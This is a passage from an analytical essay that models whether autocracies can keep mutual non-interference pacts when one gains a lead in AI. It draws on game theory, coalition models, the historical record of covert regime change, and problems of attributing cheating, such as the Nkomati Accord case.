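A weaker ruler could try to keep the leader loyal with concessions, as the weaker firm did. Suppose his power to retaliate has weakened so much that h is 0.8, and he offers concessions that make the pact worth 1.2 to the leader instead of 1. The leader now needs a success rate of 57 per cent, up from 29 per cent, which fully makes up for the lost power to retaliate. Whether the weaker ruler should offer concessions depends partly on what they are. Fish or farmland would do little for the leader's AI programme, but cheap electricity for its data centres might increase the leader's advantage.

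### How large the gap is

Comparisons of American and Chinese AI usually count how many months Chinese models take to match American models' test scores. None of these tests measures the power to topple a government. A model that is better at mathematics or programming may be no better at persuading a colonel to betray his president. The tests also leave out anything a government has built in secret.

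These comparisons also don't show how much work each side can do with its models. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China might stay close to the United States by following quickly, or by stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But he adds that China's shortage of computing power could leave it uncompetitive even with the same models. Suppose two intelligence services have identical systems, but one can run 100,000 copies at once and the other 10,000. The gap between them in months is zero, but the first can watch or write to ten times as many officers.

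For a pact between autocracies, the gap between China and Russia is also more relevant than the one between the United States and China, because China and Russia are likelier partners. Delaney thinks that Russia, unlike China, cannot compete in AI. If so, China and Russia may already be much further apart than the United States and China are, which would make any pact between them unequal from the start.

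### Could a lead be decisive against a nuclear power?

Nuclear weapons have the largest effect in the table, so it matters whether a large enough lead in AI could cancel that effect. Delaney sets out the case that it could, drawing on *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. If one state automates AI research first, its systems can help build better systems, which then speed up the next round. A small lead could become a very large one, as Patell and Guest also accept. The leader could use it to hold back its rivals' AI programmes while it built an economic and industrial advantage, and eventually a military one, possibly including weapons nobody else had thought of. On this view there is plenty of room for such growth, because chip production and algorithms could both still improve by many orders of magnitude.

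Delaney estimates about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect, rightly or wrongly, to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had AI that exceeded human ability in every strategically important field.

The political scientist James Fearon makes the opposing case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that a state leading in AI would need either a first strike that destroyed all its rival's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them, and he thinks AI is unlikely to provide either.

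In a first strike, the attacker would have to find and destroy the defender's submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation, so even a very capable AI system could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could use decoys to make the task harder. A cyber-attack on the defender's command network would probably disable it only for a while, and the defender could guard against one by isolating the network more strictly.

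A defence faces similar problems. It would have to stop missiles that change course unpredictably, and a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities. Delaney himself lists nuclear deterrence as a reason to doubt that a lead would be decisive. He considers a plan to jam a rival's missile launchers with tiny explosive drones, and expects that the drones would miss enough launchers to leave the rival with perhaps dozens of warheads.

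Fearon's example is North Korea, which has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. With nuclear weapons, it can deter an invasion on its own. Fearon compares older conflicts between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. In an auction, the side that cares more about the prize may outbid a stronger opponent, and Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

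Fearon has the better argument on invasion, because the attacker must find nearly every weapon, while a few surviving weapons are enough for the defender. His opponents can correctly reply that nobody knows the limits of a system far more intelligent than people, but that reply would support almost any prediction.

Fearon's argument is less reassuring to a ruler who fears the acts that a non-interference pact forbids. Fearon imagines AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control a country's nuclear weapons, or even its leaders, and admits that he is "not sure what could be done in that case", though he considers such powers unlikely. But a plotter needs only a few officers in the right posts, and intelligence services have long tried to recruit such people by ordinary means.

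A threat of nuclear retaliation, like any other, matters mainly if the plot fails, and then only if the ruler would use his weapons. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that he would, and that failure otherwise brings the usual hostility. With v = 1.5, the leader behind the plot then needs a 70 per cent chance of success, compared with 92 per cent if failure were certain to bring nuclear retaliation. If the chance of nuclear retaliation is 1 per cent, the leader needs 57 per cent, hardly more than if the ruler had no nuclear weapons. These thresholds depend on how bad the leader thinks a nuclear war would be. If he values it at −100 per period instead of −5, even a 1 per cent risk raises the threshold to 76 per cent. Nuclear weapons can still deter subversion, but much less reliably than they deter invasion.

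One of Fearon's points helps the weaker ruler. A coup happens once and cannot be fully rehearsed, so a leader may not know whether his chance of success is 30 per cent or 60 per cent. Fearon expects cyber-attacks to create similar uncertainty about military plans. A government that cannot tell whether the enemy is inside its networks will have less faith in any complicated operation, and he thinks this could favour peace slightly if both sides were about equally affected. A leader who was sure his own networks were clean would have fewer such doubts.

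### How often outsiders bring down a government

The record of foreign plots gives some idea of s before advanced AI. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert and 6 overt attempts by the United States to change foreign governments during the Cold War. The covert ones included assassinations, sponsored coups and secret help for dissidents.

*Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a set of scholarly reviews of the book, reports that 39 per cent of the covert attempts replaced the leader they targeted. Downes and O'Rourke (2018) put the figure at one third in *The Trump administration wants regime change in Iran*.

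A plot against an entrenched autocracy would probably succeed less than one third of the time. Rovner and colleagues report that the United States did best against weak states that were both democracies and allies. According to an article in the national security magazine War on the Rocks, the vast majority of successes were of this kind, such as secret support for parties in France and Italy that kept communists out of power. Backing armed or organised opponents worked much less well. *Светкавичната операция срещу Мадуро ще отприщи хаос във Венецуела*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper Sega, reports that foreign dissidents supported by the United States toppled the target regime in only about 10 per cent of cases.

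In the model, with v = 1.5, a 39 per cent chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile if the partner's retaliation is weak, but not if failure brings lasting hostility. A 10 per cent chance is too low in both cases.

This record is also the best evidence available of how a lead affects s. The United States was far richer and better armed than most of its targets, yet it failed more often than it succeeded. A large lead in general power evidently did not give it much control over who governed elsewhere. A lead in AI might do more, because AI could supply what foreign plotters usually lack, such as knowledge of who is disloyal and a safe way to reach them. But a target with capable AI could use it to find the same people first. These figures cover only one country during one period, and the United States had no pact with the governments it tried to remove, so they are a rough guide at best.

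Open force can do what a plot cannot, but killing a ruler does not necessarily end his regime. The United States and Israel began a military campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026 (Jackson, *An Unlearned Lesson*, 2026). Iranian state media soon confirmed that the campaign had killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei (WTOP News, *Trump talks regime change in Iran after strikes*, 2026). *Trump Risks It All on Regime Change Abroad*, a critical opinion article in The American Conservative, argues that the opening strikes were meant to make the regime collapse and failed. A regime with an organised party, army or clergy may be able to replace a dead leader faster than foreigners can take advantage of his death.

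### What the winner gets

A successful plot is worth much less than it seems if the new government soon turns hostile or cannot govern. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Downes and O'Rourke 2016) found that imposing a new regime harms relations between the two states more often than it improves them. Their 2018 article attributes this to the position of the new leader, who has to satisfy both the foreigners who put him in power and his own people. His people may rebel if he obeys his patrons, but his patrons may remove him too if he listens to his people.

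For that article, Downes and O'Rourke studied successful overt regime changes worldwide over 200 years, along with the American covert attempts. In the ten years after one state had overthrown another's government, the two were as likely to fight as pairs of states in which neither had done so. If the intervening state had installed a dictator, they were more likely to fight. This result is especially relevant to a pact between autocrats, because an autocrat who overthrows another will probably install a third.

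Rovner and colleagues report that governments installed by American plots were no more likely than others to increase their trade with the United States or to vote with it at the United Nations. Regimes that survived a plot moved further from American preferences and were considerably more likely to enter an armed dispute with the United States. In the model's terms, v has often been only a little above 1, and h has been well below 1.

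Many of the targets also became less stable. Regime change made civil war and the violent removal of later leaders more likely, according to a summary by the Institute for Security and Conflict Studies at George Washington University of Alexander Downes's *Catastrophic Success* (2021), which compiles two centuries of cases. Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work* reports that more than 40 per cent of the states that go through regime change have a civil war within ten years.

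Suppose a friendly new government is worth 1.5 per period and a civil war next door is worth 0.5. A 40 per cent chance of civil war lowers the average value of success from 1.5 to 1.1. With h = 0.4, the leader then needs an 86 per cent chance of success, up from 55 per cent.

However, E-International Relations' *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change* cites research finding that imposing a new regime after a war keeps the peace more reliably than sending peacekeepers. But this may be because a war that removes a government often breaks the state too, leaving it unable to attack anyone for a while. A ruler who only wants to stop fearing his neighbour might accept that outcome.

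Governments also tend to attack regimes with which they already have bad relations, so some of the later trouble would probably have happened anyway, and the record may make regime change look worse than it is. But much of that record concerns the United States, which is an ocean away from most of its targets. If China helped bring down the Russian government, or Russia the Chinese one, refugees and armed groups could cross a long land border, and nobody could be sure who would end up with the nuclear weapons.

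Surveillance systems supplied by the patron might make his victory last longer, but they could also weaken his control over the new leader. A leader who no longer fears rebellion can safely obey his patron, but he also needs him less. The patron might try to keep control by running the systems himself, so that he could switch them off if the new leader disobeyed. Nobody has tested whether this arrangement would last, and a proud general might look for a way out of it as soon as he took office.

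### An obedient partner instead of a fallen one

A leader who could overthrow his partner may prefer to give him orders. Delaney points out that even a state with a decisive strategic advantage might lose more than it gained by crushing a rival. It would lose trade and divert resources from its own rapid growth, and some of its cities might still be at risk. A partner who fears being overthrown can offer much of what conquest would bring, such as votes, minerals and military bases, and he will keep policing his country at his own expense.

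The Cold War offers some support for this. Al Jazeera's *باحث أميركي* summarises the view of Richard Haass, a former American official, that the United States rejected regime change as its policy towards the Soviet Union and chose containment, which aimed to change Moscow's behaviour. This restraint was incomplete, since O'Rourke's cases include an American operation in Soviet Ukraine. But Washington took greater risks at the edges of Soviet power than at its centre.

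If a partner's obedience makes the pact more valuable to the autocrat ahead in AI, it also makes the pact more likely to last, just as a larger market share keeps a low-cost firm in a cartel. The partner may keep his throne but lose much of his independence. A leader who dictates his partner's foreign policy and choice of ministers is interfering in his affairs in the ordinary sense, even if no one is plotting a coup.

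The leading state can also replace the other regime's ruler, which goes further than giving orders but stops short of destroying the regime. In Venezuela, according to The American Conservative, the United States replaced President Nicolás Maduro with his more cooperative vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, and left much of the system in place. WTOP News suggested that Washington might want something similar in Iran, if it could find officials there willing to work with it.

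Such replacements have a poor historical record. Responsible Statecraft (2021), reviewing Downes's book, says that swapping one leader for another is the most common kind of regime change, the most likely to fail and the most likely to cause civil war. A ruler with a lead in AI might still believe he could do better, especially if his partner's police and army ran on software that would work just as well for a new ruler. Replacing the partner might not even breach a pact that protected only the state or the ruling party.

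## Pacts among three or more powers

In a pact between two rulers, a successful plot removes the only one who would have retaliated. If the pact had three members, a third ruler would remain and have to wonder whether he is next. That worry can protect all three rulers or unite two of them against the third, depending on how power is divided.

### Why nobody moves first

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, study which groups can hold together when nobody can enforce a promise. They designed their model for struggles inside a regime, such as Stalin's Politburo, so applying it to states is an extension. They assume that each player's power is a single number and that allies can add their numbers together. In the simplest version, any group with more than half of the total power can eliminate everyone else, and its members may then turn on each other.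 The survivors share the spoils in proportion to their power, so each player wants to survive alongside as few others as possible.

A coalition is *self-enforcing* if no smaller group inside it could remove the other members and then remain stable. A group that would then remove some of its own members is no threat, because those members would expect this and refuse to join.

Suppose ruler A has a power of 3, B has 4 and C has 5. Any two of them have more than half of the total of 12, so they could remove the third. But the stronger of the remaining two would then have more than half of their combined power and could remove the weaker. If A helped B or C, his ally would remove him next. If B helped C, C would remove B. Every plot needs the help of a ruler who would be removed next, so all three stay in power even if they do not trust each other.

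If C's power rises to 8, he is stronger than A and B combined and can remove both alone. The threshold is 7, which is 1.75 times B's power. If power were just AI capability and it doubled every four months, C would need a lead of just over three months on B. If it doubled every year, he would need almost ten months. Real power also includes armies and money, which grow much more slowly.

If we add a ruler D with a power of 10 to the earlier example of 3, 4 and 5, he is by far the strongest but has less than half of the new total of 22. A, B and C have 12 between them and already know that they can live together afterwards, so they remove him. D cannot save himself by recruiting one or two of them, because he would have more than half of the power in any such group and could remove his recruits later. His strength makes him a target at 10, but with a power of 13 he could remove all three others.

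Adding members does not reliably make a pact safer, even when all of them are about equally strong. In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, three nearly equal players can hold together but four cannot, since any three can expel the fourth and remain stable. Groups of five and six also fail. Seven can hold together because a majority needs at least four players, and groups of four, five or six would fall apart after winning. No real ruler would rely on such exact counts. But *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016), which models bargaining and war among any number of countries whose strength changes over time, also finds that the number of countries has no consistent effect on peace. Peace was easier to sustain when countries were equally strong, or when something preserved existing inequalities. A growing lead in AI would violate both conditions.

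### The trust problem among the leader's opponents

The model so far leaves out future changes in power. If everyone knows that C's power will grow from 5 to 8 in three years, C and the other two face a commitment problem. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows how large, rapid shifts of power like this one can lead to war.

A and B have 7 between them today, so they could remove C before he grows. But B would then be stronger than A, and A has no more reason to believe B's promises than C's. The coalition that would have to solve the first commitment problem therefore has a second one of its own. In the strict version of the model, A expects B to betray him at once, so he prefers to wait and at least keep his throne for three more years.

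Suppose instead that A thinks there is some chance that B would keep his word for good. While all three rulers remain, A gets 3/12 of the benefits each year. With a discount factor of 0.9, three years of these benefits are worth 0.25 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81), or about 0.68. If A and B remove C and B keeps his word, A gets 3/7 every year, which is worth about 4.3. If B betrays him immediately, A gets nothing. Joining B is therefore better for A if he thinks the chance that B will keep his word is above 16 per cent. If C were not growing, A could expect his quarter for ever, and that chance would have to be above 58 per cent.

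Fear of a rising leader can therefore make up for a good deal of distrust. But the calculation favours the plotters by assuming that they are certain to win without losses. If the attack had only an even chance of success and A would lose his throne if it failed, he would need twice as much confidence in B, or about 32 per cent.

History suggests that A is right to worry. Phillips and Wolford (2021), in *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, report that in 12 of the 26 coalitions that have won wars since 1815, at least two members later went to war with each other. Their explanation, similar to the one here, is that when power shifts inside a winning coalition, its members may no longer keep to the settlement. They also find that the winners can stay together if the defeated side remains strong and wants revenge, because they still need one another.

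This gives A a reason to spare C. If A and B only sabotage C's data centres, keeping C at 5, the original balance returns and neither has to trust the other. They could even cut C's power to 2, because A and C would still outweigh B. If they cut it below 1, B would be stronger than A and C combined. So the weakest member of an alliance against a leader should want to stop the leader's growth without destroying him. It is unclear whether anyone could limit C's power so precisely, and C would have a strong reason to rebuild in secret.

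### When every state is needed

Political scientists had studied a similar question for much longer, calling it the balance of power. In *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1986) assumed that national leaders want more resources but care first about their countries' survival. *System stability and the balance of power*, a chapter in a book by Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989), extended the theory to any number of countries.

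In the book, Niou and colleagues define two kinds of stability. A system is stable if no state faces the loss of its sovereignty, though states may still lose territory or money. Resources are stable if the division of wealth and power can change only because some economies grow faster than others.

The theory's prediction depends on which states are essential. A state is essential if some group of states would win with it and lose without it. If every state is essential, none disappears. With powers of 3, 4 and 5, all three states are essential, because any two would beat the third. With powers of 3, 4 and 8, the two weaker states are not essential, because the strongest would beat them even if they joined forces. Up to this point, the theory matches that of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin.

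The two theories make different predictions about D, the ruler with 10. In the balance-of-power theory, all four rulers survive because each is essential. D can form a majority with any one of the others, and A, B and C can beat him only if all three take part. When they threaten D, he can give part of his power to one of them. If he gives 6 to C, C has 11 and the other three together have 11, so neither side can beat the other. D has lost more than half of his power but remains a ruler. In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, nobody can hand over power in this way, so the others remove D.

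A threatened autocrat could probably give away some of what makes him strong, such as chips, oilfields or a border province. But the deadlock lasts only while C has exactly half, and any further progress in C's AI would end it. *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1990) drops the assumption that anyone enforces agreements. It claims only that a balance of power protects every state in at least one abstract world, which does not show that the actual world is like that one.

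### Nuclear weapons and distance

Nuclear weapons undermine the assumption that a majority can eliminate everyone else. Defense Priorities (2025), an American think tank that favours fewer foreign commitments, argues that nuclear weapons suppress conventional war between states that have them. If A has them, B and C may be able to remove him only by subversion, however powerful they are together.

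But nuclear weapons can also make a third ruler less safe. In the example, A refuses to help B against C because B would remove him afterwards. If A and B both have nuclear weapons and C has none, A has much less to fear from B, and the two can attack C together. The same applies if AI makes A's regime impossible to overthrow, or if A and B have learned to trust each other. C is safe only because his enemies fear one another, so a strong friendship between two members of a pact puts the others at greater risk.

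Distance also matters, since a ruler can seldom use all his power far from home. If A could bring only a quarter of his strength to bear on C, he and B would have 4.75 against C's 5, and C would no longer have to fear them. Niou and colleagues, whose theory includes geography, find a basic conflict between balancers and central powers. A balancer is a state that can shift its weight between sides, as Britain tried to do in Europe. A central power has rivals on several sides and wants to keep them from combining against it. AI might make distance matter less for subversion, since messages can reach officers across an ocean as easily as across a river.

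### Allies outside the pact

Members of a pact may also seek help from states that never joined it. When C has 8, A and B need only a little more than 1 from an outsider to outweigh him. But the outsider might not come. Defense Priorities argues that a nuclear power's promise to protect another state is less credible when that state's fate is not vital to the protector. A foreign autocrat's survival will seldom be vital to an outsider. Wolford, Landry and Galambos (2026), in *Collective Deterrence*, modelled a great power that defends the existing order with several partners. In their model, a stronger great power deters challengers better, but its partners are also more inclined to leave the effort to it.

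An alliance also takes time to build, and C can attack before it is ready. *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation* (Benson and Smith, 2021) models two states trying to form an alliance against a third. Each attempt succeeds with some probability, and the target may go to war in the meantime. The allies can prevent this by offering the target concessions until the alliance is complete.

A simplified calculation shows when such an offer is enough. Suppose war would give C half of what is in dispute every year, but only a fifth once the alliance is complete. With a discount factor of 0.9, fighting now is worth 0.5/0.1, or 5. The most the allies can offer him is everything in dispute this year. If r is the chance that they complete the alliance next year, accepting is worth

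1 + 9 × (0.5 − 0.3r).

This is at least 5 only if r is below about 18 per cent. If the alliance would reduce C's share in a war only to two-fifths, r can be as high as 55 per cent. The allies can therefore keep the peace if the alliance is weak or slow enough, which is why Benson and Smith expect them to limit it deliberately. They find this pattern in 1990, when the Soviet Union accepted a united Germany in NATO in return for large loans, limits on troops and an agreed timetable for withdrawing its own soldiers.

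If the alliance forms very quickly, C may not have time to act. This helps explain why Benson and Smith, who surveyed the years 1817 to 2007, found little evidence of wars started to stop an alliance. China's attack on Quemoy and other Nationalist-held islands in 1954 may have been an exception, since many scholars consider it a failed attempt to prevent an alliance between Taiwan and the United States. AI might shorten the time such an attempt takes, because planting malicious software may require less preparation than an invasion.

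A hostile outside power can also protect a pact's weaker members, because the strongest member needs their help against it. Suppose C has 8 and the outsider has 10. C can match the outsider only with A or B on his side, so he can remove one of them but not both. If the outsider has 13, he needs both. For a pact between autocracies today, the outsider would most likely be the United States, so American decline might leave the weaker members less safe. This protection would fail if C could take over the resources of a partner he had removed, for example by running the country through a client.

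### Copies and thefts

A country may be able to steal its neighbour's AI without sending an army, which it could not do with coal mines. Delaney suggests that China could stay close to the United States by copying its models or stealing their weights, and the weaker members of a pact could do the same to the strongest. If A and B each keep their power above half of C's, their combined power will exceed C's. To do this, each must stay less than one doubling behind, which means less than four months if capability doubles every four months and less than a year if it doubles every year. Two followers can therefore tolerate a lead that would alarm either of them alone. But they need computing power as well as the stolen software, and they must still be willing to act together.

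Theft by only one of them can help the other. If B steals enough to reach 7 while C has 8 and A still has 3, any two can again remove the third, but the stronger of the two could then remove the weaker, so all three stay. If B steals enough to equal C exactly, neither can remove the other, and they can safely remove A. An exact tie is unlikely, but two rulers who believe they are evenly matched might behave the same way.

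The possibility of theft also means nobody can be sure of the numbers. A may think he is in a pact of 3, 4 and 5 when C has already stolen enough from a foreign laboratory to reach 8.

### Whom to admit

A new member can save a pact that was about to fail. Suppose three members have powers of 2, 3 and 10, so the strongest can remove the other two. If a fourth ruler with a power of 6 joins, the three weaker members have a combined power of 11 and could remove the strongest. But the rulers with 2 and 3 refuse to take part, because the ruler with 6 could then remove them both. The ruler with 10 can no longer win alone, and nobody will help him because he would remove them next, so all four stay in the pact.

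Other newcomers do the opposite:

| Existing members | New member | Outcome in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 10 | 6 | All four stay |
| 3, 4, 5 | 2 | The members with 2, 3 and 4 remove the one with 5 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 10 | The old members remove the new one |
| 3, 4, 5 | 13 | The new member removes all the others |

In the second row, perhaps the most surprising, a small newcomer makes it possible for A and B to act against C. They could not do so before because A did not trust B, but A and the newcomer together outweigh B and can stop B from turning on either of them. The dissertation *Commitment and conflict*, which adds a third actor to a standard model of bargaining and war, similarly finds that a change may cause war if it leads states to switch allies.

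An extra member therefore stabilises a pact if it makes the leader beatable while the leader's opponents still cannot trust one another. If it also enables them to trust one another, the leader becomes a target. China, Russia and the Central Asian states may partly fit the stable case, because the smaller governments are unlikely to want to help Russia against China and then be left alone with Russia. This is conjecture, since nobody can quantify these states' power.

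Even the safer pattern leaves little room for uneven progress. In the pact of 2, 3, 6 and 10, the strongest ruler can remove all the others once he gains a little over 10 per cent on them. If power were AI capability and doubled every four months, that gain would take about two and a half weeks of extra progress. He would also have had good reason to keep the ruler with 6 out of the pact.

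## Cheating that the partner cannot see or prove

In the models so far, the rulers knew how strong everyone was and who was behind every failed plot, but real rulers would be sure of neither. A member of a pact can hide both a plot against his partner and the progress in AI that would give the plot a good chance of success.

### Hidden progress and hidden plots

Secret progress in AI may not break a pact. The charter of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, for example, does not oblige members to tell one another what their computers can do. A ruler who found out that his partner had secretly built a much better system would have good reason to worry, but he could not accuse his partner of a breach. He also might not find out, because satellites can photograph a data centre, and its power supply gives a rough idea of how much computing happens inside, but neither shows how good the software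 is.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks this uncertainty is more dangerous than powerful AI itself. In her chapter of a collection she wrote with colleagues, she worries about a long period before human-level AI in which states misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. However, autocrats seem unlikely to be that open.

A plot against a fellow ruler breaks the pact, but the victim has to detect it first. He might learn that a general has a second telephone, or that his interior ministry's network sends data abroad at night. He then has to attribute the plot, or work out who is responsible. If he also wants other governments to help punish the culprit, he needs proof that they will accept, and they may not trust his secret police.

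Even if a ruler does fairly well at every stage, most plotters will escape punishment. Suppose he notices half of all failed plots and correctly identifies who was behind half of those. He can then retaliate on his own judgement for 25 per cent of failed plots. If he needs allies and can convince them in only 30 per cent of those cases, the figure drops to 7.5 per cent. So proof matters most to a weak ruler, who cannot punish a strong partner alone.

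### Punishing a partner who kept his word

A government can also suspect a plot where there is none. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies this problem in cartels whose members agree to produce less to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so when the price falls, it cannot tell whether another firm cheated or customers bought less.

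The firms in the model agree on a trigger price. While the market price stays above it, they keep to the agreement. If the price drops below it, they all compete for a fixed number of periods and then return to the agreement. A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes a price war more likely, and the agreement holds if that added risk costs the firm at least as much as it gains.

No firm in this model ever cheats, and all of them know it. When the price falls, they understand that demand was weak, but they start a price war anyway. If they didn't, firms could cheat without fear of a price war, and the agreement would unravel. Price wars like these don't occur under Friedman's grim trigger, because in his model a low price can only mean that someone has cheated. Green and Porter concluded that repeated price wars, which look like a series of failed cartels, may be part of a single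 cartel that works.

The same logic means that even honest rulers lose some of the benefit of a pact. If each year brings a 5 per cent chance of a wrongful accusation, they should expect one about every 20 years, with a 40 per cent chance of at least one in the first ten. In the earlier example of a breach that leaves the partner in power, such as funding his exiles, keeping the pact is worth 1 a year, cheating brings 2 in the year it happens, and hostility is worth 0.4 a year. If an alarming event has a 5 per cent chance of happening in a year when both behave and a 50 per cent chance when one cheats, and the discount factor is 0.9, hostility must last seven years after each alarm to make cheating unprofitable. Two rulers who never cheat would then spend about a quarter of their time as enemies.

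If cheating raised the chance of an alarm only to 30 per cent, even the threat of permanent hostility would not deter it. Deterrence requires signs of a plot to be much more common when there is a plot than when there is none.

Rulers also lack a signal that both sides can see. Green and Porter assume that every firm sees the same price, so the firms all start and end a price war together. An autocrat might retaliate for an event that his partner has never heard of, and this would look to the partner like an unprovoked attack.

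In November 2026, Microsoft's email stopped working, flights stopped across the United States, and JPMorgan Chase's banking services went down, according to *'It's not fine'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). An outage also hit the National Security Agency's classified internal network. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reported that the Director of National Intelligence told Congress he had no indication of a foreign attack, and that the FBI had found no malicious activity. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, told the Los Angeles Times that a common culprit seemed very unlikely but that nobody could rule one out. A suspicious autocrat with a trigger rule might have broken off relations with another state that week.

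AI may make such weeks more frequent. Senator Mark Warner argued that AI now finds weaknesses in so many systems so quickly that companies and agencies have to patch them all at once. Hurried patches can cause failures. If innocent alarms in the example doubled to 10 per cent a year, the rulers would need 15 years of hostility after each one. They would then spend more time as enemies than as partners, though neither had done anything wrong.

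### How likely must it be that the plotter is caught?

Plots that aim to remove the partner need a different calculation. In the earlier model, a failed plot always turned the partner hostile. Let d now be the chance that he traces a failed plot to the ruler behind it. If he does not, the pact carries on as before and is still worth 1 in each period. If he does, it is worth h. Success is worth v, as before, whether or not anyone finds out later. A plot with a chance of success s then pays when

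s(v − 1) > (1 − s) × d × (1 − h).

The left side is the plotter's expected gain, and the right side is his expected loss from being caught. With s at 10 per cent, v = 1.5 and h = 0.4, the gain is 0.05 and the loss is 0.54 × d, so the plot is worth trying if d is below about 9 per cent. When the partner always traced failed plots, the same ruler needed a 55 per cent chance of success, so secrecy can make plots worth trying even when they are much less likely to succeed.

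The table gives the chance of being traced below which a plot pays, with v = 1.5 throughout.

| Plot's chance of success | If tracing brings a chill in relations (h = 0.8) | If it brings lasting hostility (h = 0.4) | If it brings nuclear retaliation (h = −5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 28% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 63% | 21% | 2% |
| 30% | Pays even if always traced | 36% | 4% |

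These numbers are also invented, but the last column suggests that a severe punishment can make up for poor detection if the plotter believes the victim would carry it out despite being uncertain.

A plotter whose failures stay secret can also try again. Suppose each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and the partner traces 5 per cent of failures. A ruler who keeps trying has about a 69 per cent chance of succeeding before he is caught. If the partner traces 9 per cent of failures, that chance falls to roughly 55 per cent, the original model's threshold. The older condition therefore still applies if s means the chance of succeeding before getting caught, which can be far higher than the chance that any one plot succeeds.

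Hidden progress in AI makes this worse for the victim, because he cannot tell what share of failed plots he needs to trace. If he traces 15 per cent and his partner's AI is only as good as his own, as he thinks, a plot has a 10 per cent chance of success, as in the earlier example, and he traces enough failures to deter it. But if the partner is secretly four times as capable, the plot's chance is 31 per cent and the victim would have to trace 37 per cent of failures. The partner's better AI may also help him cover his tracks, which would lower d when the victim needs it to be higher.

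### Rebels next door

Governments have long practised one kind of hidden breach, arming a neighbour's rebels. *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* describes funding, sheltering and sponsoring rebels as one of the most common ways states confront their enemies.

Kenneth Schultz explains in *The Enforcement Problem in Coercive Bargaining* (2010) why agreements have trouble stopping secret aid to rebels. Suppose a government threatens war unless its neighbour stops helping the rebels. War would hurt both sides, so some compromise would usually suit both better. But the neighbour can secretly resume the aid at any time, so a promise to stop may be worth very little to the victim, whereas war would at least do the neighbour some damage. The two can therefore end up fighting even though both would have preferred a deal that held.

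Schultz found that armed disputes between two states were substantially more likely when one supported rebels against the other. These disputes were also deadlier, and violence was more likely to recur. He concluded that an agreement to limit such support will probably not reduce violence between the states unless someone monitors compliance or the victim gives the sponsor something in return.

In the extended model, a concession can help deter cheating. If the victim makes the pact worth 1.2 to his partner instead of 1, a plot with a 10 per cent chance of success is worthwhile only if the chance of being traced is below 4 per cent, compared with 9 per cent without the concession. This works only if the partner loses the concession when the victim catches him, so a yearly payment would deter him much better than a province he has already received.

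A neighbour may also break such an agreement without meaning to. *Weak sovereignty and interstate war* points out that armed groups may continue cross-border attacks against their own government's wishes. Policing them costs that government money, and failing to stop them damages its reputation. A state that sees armed men crossing its border cannot easily tell whether the government hosting them opposes the attacks or is lying when it says so.

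On 16 March 1984, South Africa, which had a white-minority government, and Mozambique, a one-party socialist state, signed the Nkomati Accord. Each promised not to let anyone use its territory for attacks on the other. In practice, Mozambique was to stop sheltering fighters of the African National Congress, and South Africa was to stop supporting RENAMO, the rebel movement that was devastating the Mozambican countryside. A joint security commission would handle complaints of violations, but it consisted only of representatives of the two governments.

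Mozambique soon expelled hundreds of ANC members, but RENAMO's war got worse. Mozambique's president, Samora Machel, could easily see this, and South Africa was the obvious suspect. Yet RENAMO might have been relying on old stocks or help from private sympathisers, and South African officials denied that they were still supplying it.

Mozambique got proof by luck about 17 months after the signing. In August 1985, Zimbabwean and Mozambican troops overran RENAMO's headquarters at Gorongosa and found notebooks and diaries that an aide to the rebel leader had kept. The entries recorded continued deliveries and contacts with South African officers. Some suggested that the officers distrusted their own foreign minister, Pik Botha, and had hidden part of the operation from him. After Mozambique produced the papers, Botha admitted to some of the contacts and supplies but called them technical violations.

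This fits Schultz's argument well. The pact had almost no independent monitoring, and the stronger party could resume its support covertly. The case also shows that a government can attribute cheating correctly long before it can prove it, since Machel was probably right about South Africa for more than a year before he had evidence to show others.

### Several suspects and too much certainty

Machel had one likely suspect, but a ruler with several capable rivals would find it harder to identify the culprit. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), by Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky, models this problem. Several attackers can strike a defender, who gets only an unreliable signal of which one did it and wants to retaliate only against the guilty one.

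When a victim cannot be sure who attacked, one attacker's aggression encourages the others. Suppose rulers B and C plot against A equally often. If A discovers a plot that could have come from either, each is 50 per cent likely to be guilty. If C begins plotting three times as often as B, a similar plot is 75 per cent likely to be C's and only 25 per cent likely to be B's. B is now less suspect even though his own behaviour has not changed, so he can plot more safely. In a pact of three or more autocrats, one notorious cheat may therefore tempt other members to cheat when they would otherwise have kept to the pact.

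Baliga and his colleagues also found that better evidence can weaken deterrence. Fewer false alarms help, and so does detecting more attacks if the defender can identify the attackers just as well as before. But detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute can do harm, as can insisting on too much certainty before retaliating.

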